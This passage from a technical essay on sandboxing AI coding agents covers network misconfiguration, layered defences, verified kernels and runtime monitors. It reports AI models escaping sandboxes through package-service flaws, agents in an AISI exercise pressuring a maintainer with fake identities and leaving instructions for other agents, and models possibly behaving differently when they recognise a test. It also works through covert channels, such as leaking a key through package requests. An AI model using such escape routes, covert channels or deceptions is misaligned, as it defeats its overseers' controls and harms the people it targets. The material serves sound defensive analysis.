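| A port is declared but not open | 67 | No |
| The port number changes at every start | 35 | No |
| The container uses the host's own network | 11 | Yes |
| Labels or services that clash or point to the wrong place | 92 | Partly |

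The first row accounts for much of the 90% figure. Some developers replied that they leave network rules to whoever installs the application. The rate also ranged from 100% of applications in the collections meant for sharing to 39% of those that organisations maintained for their own use.

The 188 undeclared ports are more worrying for an analyst, because declaring a port in Kubernetes only documents it. A program can open other ports, and by default every container in the cluster can connect to them. A network graph drawn from the manifests will omit these connections. Concourse, an application that builds and tests software on a group of worker machines, opened undeclared ports that lead to the workers, and through them the researchers could start their own containers. An agent anywhere in such a cluster could do the same.

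Even a correct network rule may have no effect. Kubernetes leaves enforcement to separate plugins, so a rule works only if the installed plugin supports it. Rules also don't apply to containers that use the host's own network. Bufalino and colleagues turned on the network rules in the 101 applications that included them. In 18 of these applications, other containers could still reach misconfigured ports.

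None of the six static scanners tested could detect an undeclared port, because it does not appear in the files. *KubeFence* (2025) also objects that these scanners work before deployment and do not protect the running cluster against harmful requests. Automatic repair has the same limitation. Ghorab and colleagues corrected 98.5% of faulty manifests with a language model and a program that enforces the official format, but they counted a manifest as corrected once its format was valid and the scanners reported no more problems.

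### Tying the bound to the running system

The most direct remedy is to read the settings back from the running machine and analyse those. Where the analyst reads them matters, because Docker can report that the coding agent's container is attached to a network called `mirror-only`, but the rules behind that name are in the host's packet filter. Bufalino and colleagues found that several tools described as runtime analysers only read the configuration stored in Kubernetes, which contains the same wrong port lists as the manifests. Reading the kernel's tables leaves fewer translation steps to trust. The resulting bound is sound for the settings at the moment of reading.

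A second approach is to generate the settings from a source that the analyst has checked. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, declares only the ports that other components need and uses a tool to create its network rules from those declarations. Nearly half of its applications have undeclared ports, but the generated rules are meant to close them to other components. The coding agent's owner could likewise keep the mirror's address in one file and have a program write both the container command and the firewall rules from it. A correct generator produces settings that match the source, but somebody could still edit the firewall by hand afterwards.

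A name can also come to refer to something else. The command that starts the tests refers to `test-image`, and next month that name may refer to an image with different contents. Toyoda and colleagues avoid this by identifying every image by its *digest*, a short code computed from the contents. Changing any file in the image changes the digest, so the old digest does not refer to the changed image.

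*Drift detection* compares the running settings with the approved ones at regular intervals. An exact comparison raises an alarm at every harmless edit. If the rules translate into formulas, a solver can instead look for a request that the running policy *Q* allows and the approved policy *P* does not (*Q* ∧ ¬*P*), and raise an alarm only if it finds one. Either method misses a change that somebody makes and reverses between two comparisons, and an agent can do damage before the next comparison. An hourly comparison with the intended rules would have revealed the open route early in Anthropic's seven runs, which lasted between about 10 and 34 hours each, and a comparison before the start would have revealed it in time to close it.

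The owner can also prevent some changes instead of detecting them. ActPlane loads the owner's rules before the agent starts and gives the agent no way to write to them. The agent may add rules, but only ones that add restrictions. Any settings *q* that the agent can bring about therefore satisfy *A*(*q*) ⊆ *A*(*p*), so one analysis covers the whole session. For the gate that Taneja and Weber propose, the equivalent would be to stop the agent's shell from changing the file that contains the line installing the gate. These measures don't prevent an administrator from carelessly changing the settings.

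*Attestation* is useful when the analyst can't inspect a machine directly, for example because it belongs to a partner company. While the machine starts, a security chip keeps a running summary *m* of what the machine loads. For each file *x*, it replaces *m* with

hash(*m*, hash(*x*)),

where a hash is a short code that changes if the data changes. The chip then signs the final value with a key that ordinary software can't read, and the analyst compares it with the value that the approved files would produce. A match establishes that the machine loaded exactly those files in that order, as long as the chip is trustworthy and the start-up software measures every file that matters.

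Attestation doesn't show that the approved files are any good, or that nothing has changed since the machine started. It also covers only the machine that the chip measures. If internet access depends on a separate router, the signature can be valid even while the router lets all traffic through.

Finally, the owner can try to connect to something that should be out of reach, and one successful connection refutes the bound. In Anthropic's case, a single attempt to open a public website from one of the machines would have exposed the error, whatever its cause. The owner doesn't need to know the settings to run such a test, so it can find a forgotten network interface that appears in none of the analysed files.

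Failed connections don't prove that a firewall blocks every address it should. There are 2³² IPv4 addresses, each with 65,535 usable ports for TCP and as many for UDP, and an attempt may fail only because the other machine is switched off. If the coding agent's firewall allows the mirror's whole range of 256 addresses instead of just the mirror's own, a test of ten public websites will find them all blocked but miss the 255 extra addresses, which a solver would find from the rules. A test that used only TCP could also have missed the UDP message that got past ActPlane.

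Anthropic's new practices for companies that test its less restricted models combine several of these remedies. By default, the sandbox may connect only to the service that runs the model, and testers should verify this before every evaluation. Before the first run, the model itself analyses the configuration for weaknesses and then tries to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. Testers should also monitor each run and end it if the model leaves the permitted scope. A model trying to escape searches far more cleverly than a test that tries a fixed list of addresses, but a failed attempt shows only that one model didn't find a way out in the time it had.

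Tests are also the simplest way to check whether a control works at all. Before each experiment, Toyoda and colleagues tried one action that the policy forbade, and continued only if the control blocked it and logged the refusal. They observe that a container can start before its control is ready. The test should be repeated after every system update, because the version of ActPlane they used worked on one Linux kernel and failed to load on two others.

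## What if the enforcing software has flaws?

Suppose that every effect passes through the analysed layer and that the machine runs with the right settings. The bound can still be false, because the software that enforces those settings may have a flaw. Every result so far has had the form

(*C*₁ ∧ *C*₂ ∧ … ∧ *C*ₙ) ⟹ *T* ⊆ *B*,

where *C*ᵢ is the statement that trusted component *i* behaves as specified. For the coding agent, the trusted components include the harness, Docker, the Linux kernel and the processor. If one of them misbehaves, the implication no longer proves anything about *T*, which may contain traces outside *B*.

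An analyst can work out how bad a flaw in one component would be by assuming that an attacker fully controls that component and recomputing the bound.

| Component with a flaw | What the coding agent may then reach |
|---|---|
| The harness's path check | Every file that the harness's account can read or write |
| The mirror's software | Every address that the network rules around the mirror permit |
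| The Linux kernel | Everything on the machine, and every address that the machine can reach |

The kernel is the worst place for a flaw because it enforces the mounts, the system-call filter and the container's network rules. A single flaw there can turn every set in the formula for *K* into ⊤.

### Why a good record is weak evidence

If a component has handled *n* requests without a failure, a standard calculation gives 95% confidence that it fails on fewer than about 3/*n* of requests. This holds only if future requests resemble past ones, and an agent looking for a way out of the sandbox deliberately sends unusual ones. If one ordinary request in 10¹² triggers a flaw, a service that handles 10⁹ requests a year would encounter it about once in a thousand years, but an agent that studies the software might send such a request within an afternoon. The agent need not be malicious, since it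 may only be trying to finish a task that the sandbox makes impossible.

OpenAI reports that in July 2026 its models reached the internet through previously unknown flaws in the package service meant to limit their access. The coding agent's mirror serves the same purpose.

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain et al., 2026) describes a benchmark from the UK AI Security Institute with five difficulty levels. The first models tested never succeeded at the two hardest levels, but Claude Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, succeeded at least once on every task. The researchers planted known flaws in the containers, so the benchmark measures how well models find and use flaws, not how many a well-maintained container has.

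Even mature software can have undiscovered flaws. The Bytecode Alliance's *Wasmtime's April 9, 2026 Security Advisories* (2026) reports that a three-week search with language models found 11 security flaws, two of them critical, in Wasmtime, a sandbox program that its developers already tested heavily. The search found nothing new in its last week, which is a little reassuring, but a stronger model might find more.

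### Three layers of defence

The usual response is to add layers. Suppose an agent must get through three, and each has a 10% chance of containing a flaw that the agent can find. If these chances are independent, the agent gets through all three with probability 0.1³ = 0.001.

Now suppose that the layers are a container, a packet filter and a program that monitors system calls, all on one machine. A flaw in the shared kernel defeats all three. Let *s* = 0.04 be the chance of such a flaw, and *q* the chance that a layer has a flaw of its own. Each layer still has a 10% chance of failing if

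1 − (1 − 0.04)(1 − *q*) = 0.1,

which gives *q* = 0.0625. The agent gets through all three with probability

*s* + (1 − *s*)*q*³ = 0.04 + 0.96 × 0.000244 ≈ 0.0402.

This is 40 times the earlier figure, although each layer is individually as reliable as before. A fourth layer on the same kernel would lower the result only to 0.0400, and no number of such layers can bring it below 0.04.

The same calculation applies if *s* is the chance that the agent obtains an administrator credential that can switch off every layer. Before the incident, many of OpenAI's research workloads shared one credential for the package service. OpenAI now protects its riskiest workloads with two separate sets of network controls, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding cluster.

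Even layers with nothing in common are not fully independent, because the same agent attacks all of them. Suppose the owner doesn't know whether the agent is weak, with a 1% chance of defeating each layer, or strong, with a 19% chance, and considers both equally likely. The average chance is still 10% per layer, but the chance of the agent defeating all three is (0.01³ + 0.19³)/2 ≈ 0.0034, more than three times the 0.001 it would be if the layers were independent.

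### Small components with proofs

A proof about a component covers every input, including those no user has ever sent, so it holds for an agent searching for flaws as well as for ordinary users. Proofs are most valuable for components that several layers share. If a proof cut the kernel's risk in the example from 4% to 0.4%, the agent's chance of getting through all three layers would fall from 4.02% to about 0.42%.

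Proofs of this kind take a lot of work, so designers first move as much code as possible out of the trusted part. Cedar's analyser, which evaluates single requests, already has such a proof. Proofs are harder for the software that confines an agent's programs while they run.

### seL4

seL4 is a *microkernel*, a kernel that provides only a few basic services: threads, messages between them, memory management, access control and interrupts. To use any of these services, a program must present a capability of the kind that Dennis and Van Horn introduced. Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, in *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, proved two upper bounds on what programs running on this kernel can do.

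The designer first divides the system into labelled components and writes a policy *P*, a set of triples (*a*, right, *b*) that each give component *a* the named right over component *b*. The rights include reading, writing, sending, receiving, and "grant", which lets a component pass on its capabilities.

Suppose component *a* is running and its kernel call changes the system's state from *s* to *s*′. The integrity theorem states that every difference between *s* and *s*′ is one that *P* permits *a* to make. *P* lets *a* change anything of its own. *a* may also deliver a message to a component that is waiting for one, if *P* lets it send there. It can't write to another component's memory unless *P* gives it that right.

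The other theorem concerns the spread of rights. If *R*(*s*) is the set of rights that components hold in state *s*, then

*R*(*s*) ⊆ *P* ⟹ *R*(*s*′) ⊆ *P*.

By induction, no sequence of calls can take the components' rights beyond *P*. This settles the safety question for this kernel, although no algorithm can decide it for access matrices in general. Sewell and colleagues had twice tried to prove that seL4 follows the take-grant rules. Both attempts ran into problems because one kernel call performs several take-grant steps, and the conditions for a step may not hold partway through the call. Comparing the rights with a fixed policy avoided this problem.

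The theorems apply only if the policy does not give the component making the call complete control over another component. Two components count as one if one can pass capabilities to the other. The bounds are also coarse, because a component may do anything to itself.

Neither theorem depends on the code inside a component, just as the bound on an agent does not depend on the model. Sewell and colleagues illustrate this with a device that connects a terminal to one of two networks with different secrecy levels. Its router is a complete copy of Linux, with millions of lines of code that nobody has to verify. A small manager program starts the router and connects it to a network. Because the manager has access to both networks, the theorems cannot usefully restrict it, so somebody has to verify its code separately.

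The coding agent could use the same design. The tests would run in a Linux component with rights to a copy of /work and a connection to the mirror, and the harness would take the manager's place. A flaw in that component's Linux could give the tests full control of the component but no rights outside it.

The proof has 10,500 lines and took about 10 person-months. It builds on an earlier proof that the kernel's C code does only what a more abstract description permits, so what holds for the description also holds for the code. The work on integrity revealed no violations, but the earlier proof had revealed a few errors in the specified access rights.

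### Sandboxes for machine code

*Software fault isolation* works on a smaller scale, confining untrusted code to part of a single process by restricting the machine instructions it may contain. A checker can reject unsafe code, or a compiler can produce only safe code.

Sotoudeh and Yedidia (2025), in *Automated Formal Verification of a Software Fault Isolation System*, verified the checker of a system called Lightweight Fault Isolation (LFI), which runs on ARM64 processors. In the simpler of its two versions, each sandbox is a region of 2³² bytes whose starting address is a multiple of 2³². The processor register `x21` always contains this starting address. Code may access memory only through the register `x18` or, under similar limits, through the stack pointer. The only instructions that may set `x18` compute

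`x18` = `x21` + (*r* mod 2³²),

where *r* is a value of the program's choice. If the sandbox starts at 5 × 2³² and a hostile program supplies 9 × 2³² + 16, `x18` becomes 5 × 2³² + 16, which lies inside the sandbox. The program may get the wrong data, but only its own. An eight-byte read from the last byte of the sandbox would still run over the edge, so the regions on either side are empty, and touching them stops the program.

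The checker is a list of permitted instructions, which a program may use in any order, so the proof can check each instruction separately. Like Tether's proof, it uses an inductive invariant, here the statement *I* that the special registers contain permitted values. For each permitted instruction, an SMT solver shows that if *I* is true beforehand, no access outside the sandbox succeeds, and *I* is still true afterwards unless the program has stopped.

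People had to write only the invariant, which took about 20 lines. The rest was automatic. Sotoudeh and Yedidia ran the checker on all 2³² possible instructions and verified those it accepted, which took about 20 hours on a 160-core machine for each version of LFI. They found no flaws in the checker, though earlier, unproved versions had permitted instructions that could change registers in unexpected ways.

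WebAssembly is a portable instruction format that compilers for many languages can produce. Its design confines a program to its own memory, but the format is only as safe as the software that turns it into machine code. *Provably-Safe Multilingual Software Sandboxing using WebAssembly* (Bosamiya, Lim and Parno, 2022) presents vWasm, a verified compiler that does this translation. The paper proves that for every input program, even a malicious one, if the compiled program starts in a safe state, it never accesses anything outside its sandbox.

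vWasm achieves this by inserting operations that force memory addresses into the permitted range, and the proof shows that no jump can skip them. Most of the compiler needs no proof, because the theorem doesn't require the output to do what the input meant. A translation mistake would produce a program that is wrong but still confined.

vWasm's output runs faster than an interpreter but slower than the output of ordinary compilers. Bosamiya and colleagues also built rWasm, which translates WebAssembly into a memory-safe subset of the language Rust. It is about as fast as ordinary WebAssembly compilers, but its safety depends on the Rust compiler, which has no such proof.

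The theorems for LFI and vWasm cover memory, not files or networks. To open a file, the confined code must call a function that the surrounding program provides. If that function opens any file on request, the theorems still hold, but *K* contains (read, ⊤). The analyst therefore has to derive *K* from the list of provided functions and their code.

### The LLMbda calculus

The interpreter of the LLMbda calculus, an agent language published in February 2026, labels each value as secret or public and as trusted or untrusted. *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) uses Lean to prove that secrets can't influence public results, and that untrusted data can't influence trusted results unless the program explicitly allows it.

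The interpreter also keeps a label for each conversation with the model. If secret text enters a conversation, the interpreter treats the model's later replies in that conversation as secret, along with everything that code in those replies computes.

Take two starting points that differ only in their secrets. A model's replies are random, so the theorem compares probabilities. Let *μ*₀ and *μ*₁ give the probability of each result that a public observer could see. They may add up to less than 1, because some runs never finish and the interpreter halts others for breaking a rule. The theorem states that there is an *ω*, adding up to at most 1, with

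*μ*₀ ≤ *ω* and *μ*₁ ≤ *ω* for every result.

Suppose that with one secret the agent answers "yes" or "no" with probability 0.5 each.

| With the other secret | Smallest possible *ω* | Does the theorem allow it? |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes" 0.5, "no" 0.5 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Yes |
| "Yes" 0.5, "no" 0.3, no result 0.2 | 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 | Yes |
| "Yes" 0.7, "no" 0.3 | 0.7 + 0.5 = 1.2 | No |

If every run finishes, the two sets of probabilities must be identical. If some runs don't finish, a secret may affect which ones do, and that reveals a little about the secret. Repeated attempts could reveal more, so Garby and colleagues wrote their agent's retry loop in the language itself, where the interpreter tracks it. The agent practises on simulated data until its program works and only then runs it on the real data.

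Garby and colleagues also prove that the interpreter produces each result with the probability that the language's definition assigns to it, assuming that the model's replies depend only on the conversation so far. The theorem about the language therefore applies to the running harness too. The security theorems make no assumption about what code the model's replies contain, so they hold no matter how that code is chosen.

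A program can use the command `endorse` to relabel untrusted data as trusted. Garby and colleagues prove that this can't expose secrets, but it removes the protection against untrusted data. Both successful attacks on the banking tasks depended on `endorse`. The user had asked the agent to make a payment described in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. Removing `endorse` blocks this attack, but it also reduced the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 75.0% to 62.5% with one model and from 64.6% to 54.2% with another.

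### What the proofs leave out

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists the assumptions behind that kernel's proofs, and the papers on the other systems describe theirs.

| System | Hardware | Timing | Unproved software | Specification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 | The processor and its caches; devices that access memory directly | Leaks through timing, which affect secrecy but not integrity | About 340 lines of assembly code and 1,200 lines of boot code; the proof checker | The policy, and some conditions on memory that people had to identify |
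| LFI checker | The match between the chip and ARM's description of it | Leaks through timing; conflicts between simultaneous operations | The program that sets up the sandbox and answers its requests; the solver | The invariant and the assumed memory layout |
| vWasm | The match between the chip and a description of part of its instruction set; physical attacks | Leaks through timing and through instructions that the processor runs speculatively | The proof tools, the assembler and the functions provided to the sandbox | The statement of the theorem |
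| LLMbda | The machine that runs the interpreter | How long a run takes and whether it finishes | The network call to the model, Lean's compiler, the operating system and real external tools | The labels on data, the checks in tools and every use of `endorse` |

With seL4, reviewers can concentrate on fewer than 2,000 lines of code and a few statements about hardware, which is much better than trusting a whole conventional kernel. On some processors, an automatic tool also verifies the compiled kernel, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

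The hardware assumptions can be hard to meet in practice. Many network cards write directly to memory, and a faulty driver could make such a card overwrite the kernel. The proof therefore holds for a system with such a card only if someone verifies the driver too.

Work to prove that seL4 prevents timing leaks is unfinished. In a 2026 abstract, Sison, a researcher at UNSW Sydney, reports that these attempts depend entirely on a new contract between hardware and software. If processor makers don't provide what the contract requires, the proof won't apply to their chips. This matters less to the coding agent's owner, who is worried about writes and connections, than to someone worried that a secret will leak to another program on the same machine.

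Errors in a specification are harder to deal with because a proof can't detect them. Bosamiya and colleagues report that VeriWasm, an earlier checker for compiled WebAssembly, missed a real flaw because its specification misrepresented how the code treated signed numbers.

A proof can also be correct but apply to an outdated version of a program. One of the two critical flaws in Wasmtime was in a set of compiler rules that researchers had formally verified. The developers had since changed the rules without updating the formal description. When they updated it, the verification tool found the same flaw. They now plan to run the verification every time the rules change. The owner of a sandbox might similarly repeat its analysis whenever its settings change.

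Proofs about separate components don't automatically combine into a proof about the whole system. An owner might run the LLMbda interpreter on seL4, so that one theorem guarantees limits on information flow inside the harness and the other guarantees that the tests are kept away from the harness's memory. But the interpreter's theorem assumes that Lean's compiler and the operating system run it correctly, and seL4's integrity theorem doesn't establish that. Sison describes a long-standing gap here, because what developers would expect of the kernel from its reference manual is "not quite yet what's been proved".

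## What harm is possible without leaving the permitted set?

Even if every trusted component works as specified, the proof about the coding agent rules out only *Bad*, the traces with harms that its owner listed. Let *Harm* be all the traces that the owner would regret. The proof doesn't rule out the traces in

*B* ∩ *Harm*,

which do damage while staying within the bound. One example is a run in which the agent deletes everything in /work. Adding that deletion to *Bad* would make the analyser raise an alarm, and a justified one, but only a tighter harness or sandbox would prevent the deletion.

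### Damage to files the agent may change

Repairing a program and deleting it are both writes under /work. They differ in their content and in whether the owner wanted them, but the set of effects includes neither. The owner could limit each run to twenty changed files, which would prevent mass deletion but not the loss of one irreplaceable database. The limit would also allow an agent to edit a failing test instead of repairing the program.

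*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files, 207 of which described actual harm or a demonstrated attack. Agents overwrote files in 44% of these, deleted them in 39% and leaked secrets in 17%. The harm reached beyond the project directory in 42% of the cases, and a container like the coding agent's would have prevented much of that. In the rest, the harm stayed inside the project directory, which such a container leaves writable. Of the cases with a known outcome, 40% were unrecoverable. People rarely post about an agent that did no damage, so the figures indicate what kinds of harm occur but not how often.

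### Effects that come later

A trace ends with the run, but the files the agent wrote remain. If the agent writes a script in /work and a developer runs it a week later, the script runs with the developer's permissions and without any of the container's limits.

To include such deferred effects, the analyst can check which programs outside the sandbox read each path that the agent can write. If one of them executes a file the agent wrote, as the nightly job does with a script from /work, the agent's possible effects include everything that program's account may do. Settings files are easier to overlook, but editors, shells and build tools all read files that can name a program to start. In three of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected, an agent with free access to a project changed the editor's security settings.

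The owner can make many of these files read-only, as Codex CLI does with `.git`. That won't work for the program being repaired, because the agent has to edit it and the repair is pointless unless somebody runs it. If the program then runs with access to a customer database, the agent's authority includes whatever the program may do to that database. The owner can have a person read the change first, and can run the program in its own sandbox, whose settings need the same analysis as the agent's.

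### Lampson's confinement problem

Information can also leave through channels that the rules permit. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program's owner receiving the data through a leak. He divided the possible leaks into three groups, each with a counterpart in the coding agent.

| Channel | Lampson's example | Counterpart in the coding agent |
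|---|---|---|
| Storage | A temporary file that the program's owner can look for | Files that stay in /work after the run |
| Legitimate output | The bill for the program's services | Package names sent to the mirror |
| Covert (not meant for communication at all) | The load that the program puts on the machine | The times at which requests reach the mirror |

Total isolation would close all of them, but the program could then call no other program, not even the operating system. Lampson considered this quite impractical.

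A list of approved packages narrows the second channel but doesn't close it. Suppose the mirror serves 1,023 packages and an attacker can read its log. In each time slot the agent requests one package or none, which gives 1,024 possibilities, or log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. The agent can therefore send a 128-bit key in thirteen slots while requesting only approved packages.

Noise doesn't close a covert channel either. Lampson pointed out that a suitable code gets the information through however small the program's effect on the machine, provided that it isn't zero. If an observer misreads each bit 40% of the time, the channel's capacity is

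1 + 0.4 log₂ 0.4 + 0.6 log₂ 0.6 ≈ 0.029 bits per signal.

The same key then takes about 4,400 signals, or 73 minutes at one per second.

Lampson's remedy, *masking*, lets the customer determine everything that enters the channel. The coding agent's owner could list the packages before the run and have the harness fetch all of them on a fixed schedule. Nobody could then learn anything about the key from the log, but the agent could no longer choose a package during a task.

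An easier alternative is to limit the channel's capacity and accept some leakage. With five slots per run, the requests can leak at most 50 bits per run. This limit fails over several runs because the agent can store the key in /work and send the rest later. Three runs are enough to send the whole key. Lampson's rules therefore start by requiring that a confined program keep no memory between calls.

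*AgenticOS* (2026) describes an operating system for agents that sends outside requests in fixed time windows, pads outputs to fixed sizes and, for sensitive work, restricts outputs to templates. An agent can still convey information by choosing among several legitimate phrasings, and the design is meant only to make such channels slow and easy to monitor. It is better to keep secrets from the model entirely, as the wrappers in TACIT do, though their guarantee doesn't cover timing.

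Permitted reads can also reveal more to an agent than its owner intended. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) cut off an agent's sandbox from the outside network, except for internal proxies to language models. AISI found that the agent still identified the institute by name, from domain names in the network settings and certificates. It also inferred the operator's full name and worked out part of the institute's cloud infrastructure.

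### People who act on the agent's text

The coding agent can't run a command on the host, but it can end its report by advising the owner to run one. If the network graph had a node for the owner, everything the owner can do would be reachable from the container.

AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes how agents tried to use people in this way. AISI ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times in virtual machines to test seven models. It had deliberately given the agents access to the open internet, partly so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' filters against misuse. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that these occurred in nine of the model's 43 runs. OpenAI's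 GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two actions in one run.

In the most serious case, an agent submitted harmful code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. Agents also wrote to other people directly and left text where other AI systems might take it for instructions. One agent left messages on a public website for agents working on the same exercise, and later agents found and used them, so the website served as shared storage between runs. AISI found no resulting harm, but it acknowledges that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on people's vigilance.

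The network bound held throughout. No agent tried to break out of its virtual machine, and a sound analyser would have correctly reported that the agents could connect to any address. Unlike in the incidents that Anthropic reported in July, nobody had misread the settings. A network filter can block uploads or whole sites, but it has no rule against deceiving a stranger, so wherever it allows messages, it also allows dishonest ones.

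### What a tighter bound costs

AISI could have prevented most of this by granting less access. A mirror like the coding agent's might have supplied the tools, but it would have made the exercise a less realistic test of what an attacker could do. AISI is now adding finer network controls to these exercises, and its testers will have to justify internet access each time.

Replacing *B* with a smaller bound *B*′ excludes the useful traces outside *B*′ along with the harmful ones. The policies that Zhou and colleagues enforced stopped every attack in their tests, but agents completed far fewer tasks. When useful work and harm need the same effects, such as writes in /work, no *B*′ can allow the work and exclude the harm.

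A strict sandbox can protect less than a loose one, because users switch off sandboxes that obstruct them. Suppose a loose sandbox prevents 60% of harm and everyone leaves it on, while a strict one prevents 95% but half of its users turn it off. If all users face the same risk, the strict sandbox prevents 47.5% of the harm overall. It prevents more harm than the loose one only if fewer than about 37% of users turn it off.

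In reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, sandboxes blocked test suites and builds, the harness offered to rerun the command without the sandbox, and after enough of these offers users disabled the sandbox altogether. In 80 of the 290 reports, automatic approval of the agent's actions contributed to the problem. One user turned off a protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

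Permissions written for a single task give the same protection while blocking less work. To repair one module, the coding agent needs to write only to that module's directory. The tests, the build file and the nightly job's script can stay read-only, which prevents the agent from editing the failing test and removes several deferred effects. But someone has to know in advance which files the task needs, which Zhong and colleagues argue is often impossible. Their file system, YoloFS, therefore lets the user decide on access when the agent first tries to open a file. A rule for a path can allow access, deny it, permit reading only, or ask the user. An analyst computing a bound before the run has to treat "ask" as "allow" unless they assume something about the user's answers.

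### Writes that the user can undo

YoloFS also makes the permitted writes reversible. It keeps the agent's changes in a staging area, where the agent sees them as if they had taken effect, but the real files don't change until the user commits them. The agent can't commit them itself. After every command, YoloFS takes a snapshot and lists the files that the command created, changed or deleted, so the agent can notice a mistake and return to an earlier snapshot. Staging also postpones deferred effects, since the nightly job keeps running the old script until the user commits the new one.

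To test this, Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects in which an ordinary command had a hidden destructive effect. For instance, a command meant only to check the code for errors deleted source files. Claude Code with YoloFS noticed and reversed the damage in eight projects, but accepted it as part of the job in the other three. In one of these three, a deployment script copied the source code elsewhere and then deleted the original. The original survived because the deletion was only staged, but the user would still have had to spot the deletion in the final review.

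The researchers also gave the agents 112 routine tasks, each consisting of one file operation.

| Set-up | Destructive tasks where damage occurred before the user had a say (of 11) | Routine tasks completed | User interactions per routine task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 0 | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 10 | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex | 0 | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot | 10 | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini | 9 | 75% | 2.2 |

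Codex's result of zero matches YoloFS's but is less reassuring. Codex's sandbox stopped the destructive commands, but Codex then asked the user for permission to run them outside the sandbox. The request included the command but not its hidden effects, so a user might easily have agreed.

The results for YoloFS are encouraging, but the projects had only 10 to 41 lines of code, and a missing file is much easier to notice in projects that small than in a build that changes thousands of files. The test program also granted every access request automatically, so it measured how often an agent interrupts its user but not whether real users answer sensibly.

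Undoing a change works only if nobody outside has acted on it. YoloFS can't retrieve a password once the agent has read it and sent it away, so it has to prompt for permission before the agent opens a sensitive file. YoloFS also covers only files. A harness could hold outgoing emails in a similar staging area, but this wouldn't work for a conversation in which each message depends on the last reply.

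### Approval and the model's own conduct

If an effect cannot be undone, a person can approve it beforehand. This is useful only if requests are rare and the person can understand them. Zhong and colleagues point out that approving `python3 setup.py` authorises whatever that script contains, and the longest command Codex generated in their routine tasks had 330 characters. A request to read one named key file is much easier to judge. The coding agent's owner might require approval only for accepting the finished change and adding a package to the approved list. The maintainer who refused the harmful code also performed this kind of check, but AISI had not arranged it.

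The model's own conduct has to prevent any harm that is possible within the permitted set. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios resembling the AISI incident. The models took the most serious unauthorised step in 0% to 60% of runs, depending on the model. In a related experiment, six of seven models often went ahead with actions that, when asked directly, they said would harm real people.

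Clear instructions help a good deal, but they don't always work. When the researchers edited Mythos 5's notes to say that the target was a real person, the model continued in every sample. When they added an explicit prohibition, it continued in only 3 of 25 (12%). Anthropic now sensibly asks its testing partners to state the limits of every exercise as instructions and to confirm that the exercise has a solution, because agents tend to look for other routes when the intended one is blocked.

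Low rates in such tests are also hard to interpret. The newer Claude models rarely or never took the most serious step, but they were much more likely to recognise the scenario as a test of their conduct, and they may behave differently when they don't recognise a test. GPT-5.5 never took the step either, but the main reason in its chain of thought was practical obstacles, so it might take the step where the obstacles are smaller.

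AISI (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. The owner of a test environment can nearly meet this requirement by cutting off the internet and discarding every file when the run ends. Someone whose agent answers customers can't get that close, because the agent's text has to reach people to be useful.

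## What can a runtime monitor conclude from such a model?

If a bound contains some traces that obey a rule and others that break it, static analysis can't certify that the agent will obey the rule. A monitor, a program that watches a trace as it unfolds, may still be able to determine whether the current run obeys it, often sooner if the monitor uses the bound.

Suppose /work contains a file of customer records. The coding agent's owner forbids any package fetch after the agent has read this file, because a package name could carry a customer's details to the mirror. Suppose also that the harness permanently disconnects the container from the network when it first starts the tests:

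```
    elif call.tool == "test":
        disconnect_container()
        network_open = False
        result = run_in_container("run-tests")
    elif call.tool == "fetch" and network_open:
        result = run_in_container("fetch", call.package)
```

The agent can still read the file and fetch a package before any test, so the bound contains bad traces and the analyser correctly raises an alarm. A stateful policy engine could block the fetch, whereas a monitor only reports it. Reporting is useful where blocking would disrupt too many tasks, or as a check on the engine.

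### Why the verdict stays at "unknown"

A monitor that has no information about the agent must allow for every continuation of the trace so far. After "read, test" (where "read" means reading the customer file), the next event might be a fetch, which breaks the rule, or the run might end with the rule intact. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart) defines three verdicts for a monitor to report: "satisfied" if every continuation obeys the rule, "violated" if every continuation breaks it, and "unknown" otherwise. For the coding agent, the verdict becomes "violated" as soon as a fetch follows a read, but it can't become "satisfied" until the run is over.

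In *Sliding between model checking and runtime verification* (2012), Leucker asked why a monitor should consider continuations that the program can't produce. If it considered only the program's own runs, it would reach more firm verdicts. But its verdict before the first event would then depend on all of those runs, so building the monitor would be at least as hard as verifying the program. For an agent, it would require the reachable behaviour *T*, which nobody can compute exactly. Leucker therefore uses an over-approximation of the program's runs, and for an agent the bound *B* is one. If *B* contains every sequence of events, the result is an ordinary monitor, and the tighter *B* is, the more the monitor can conclude.

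### Verdicts relative to a bound

The definitions are simplest if every complete run is infinite, so we extend any run that stops by repeating the event "ended" forever. Let *P* be the set of complete runs that obey the rule, *u* the trace so far, and *B*(*u*) the set of complete runs in *B* that begin with *u*.

| Verdict | Condition |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | *B*(*u*) is not empty, and *B*(*u*) ⊆ *P* |
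| Violated | *B*(*u*) is not empty, and *B*(*u*) ∩ *P* = ∅ |
| Unknown | *B*(*u*) contains runs that obey the rule and runs that break it |
| Outside the bound | *B*(*u*) = ∅ |

The last verdict comes from *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets* (2019) by Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, who call it "out-of-model".

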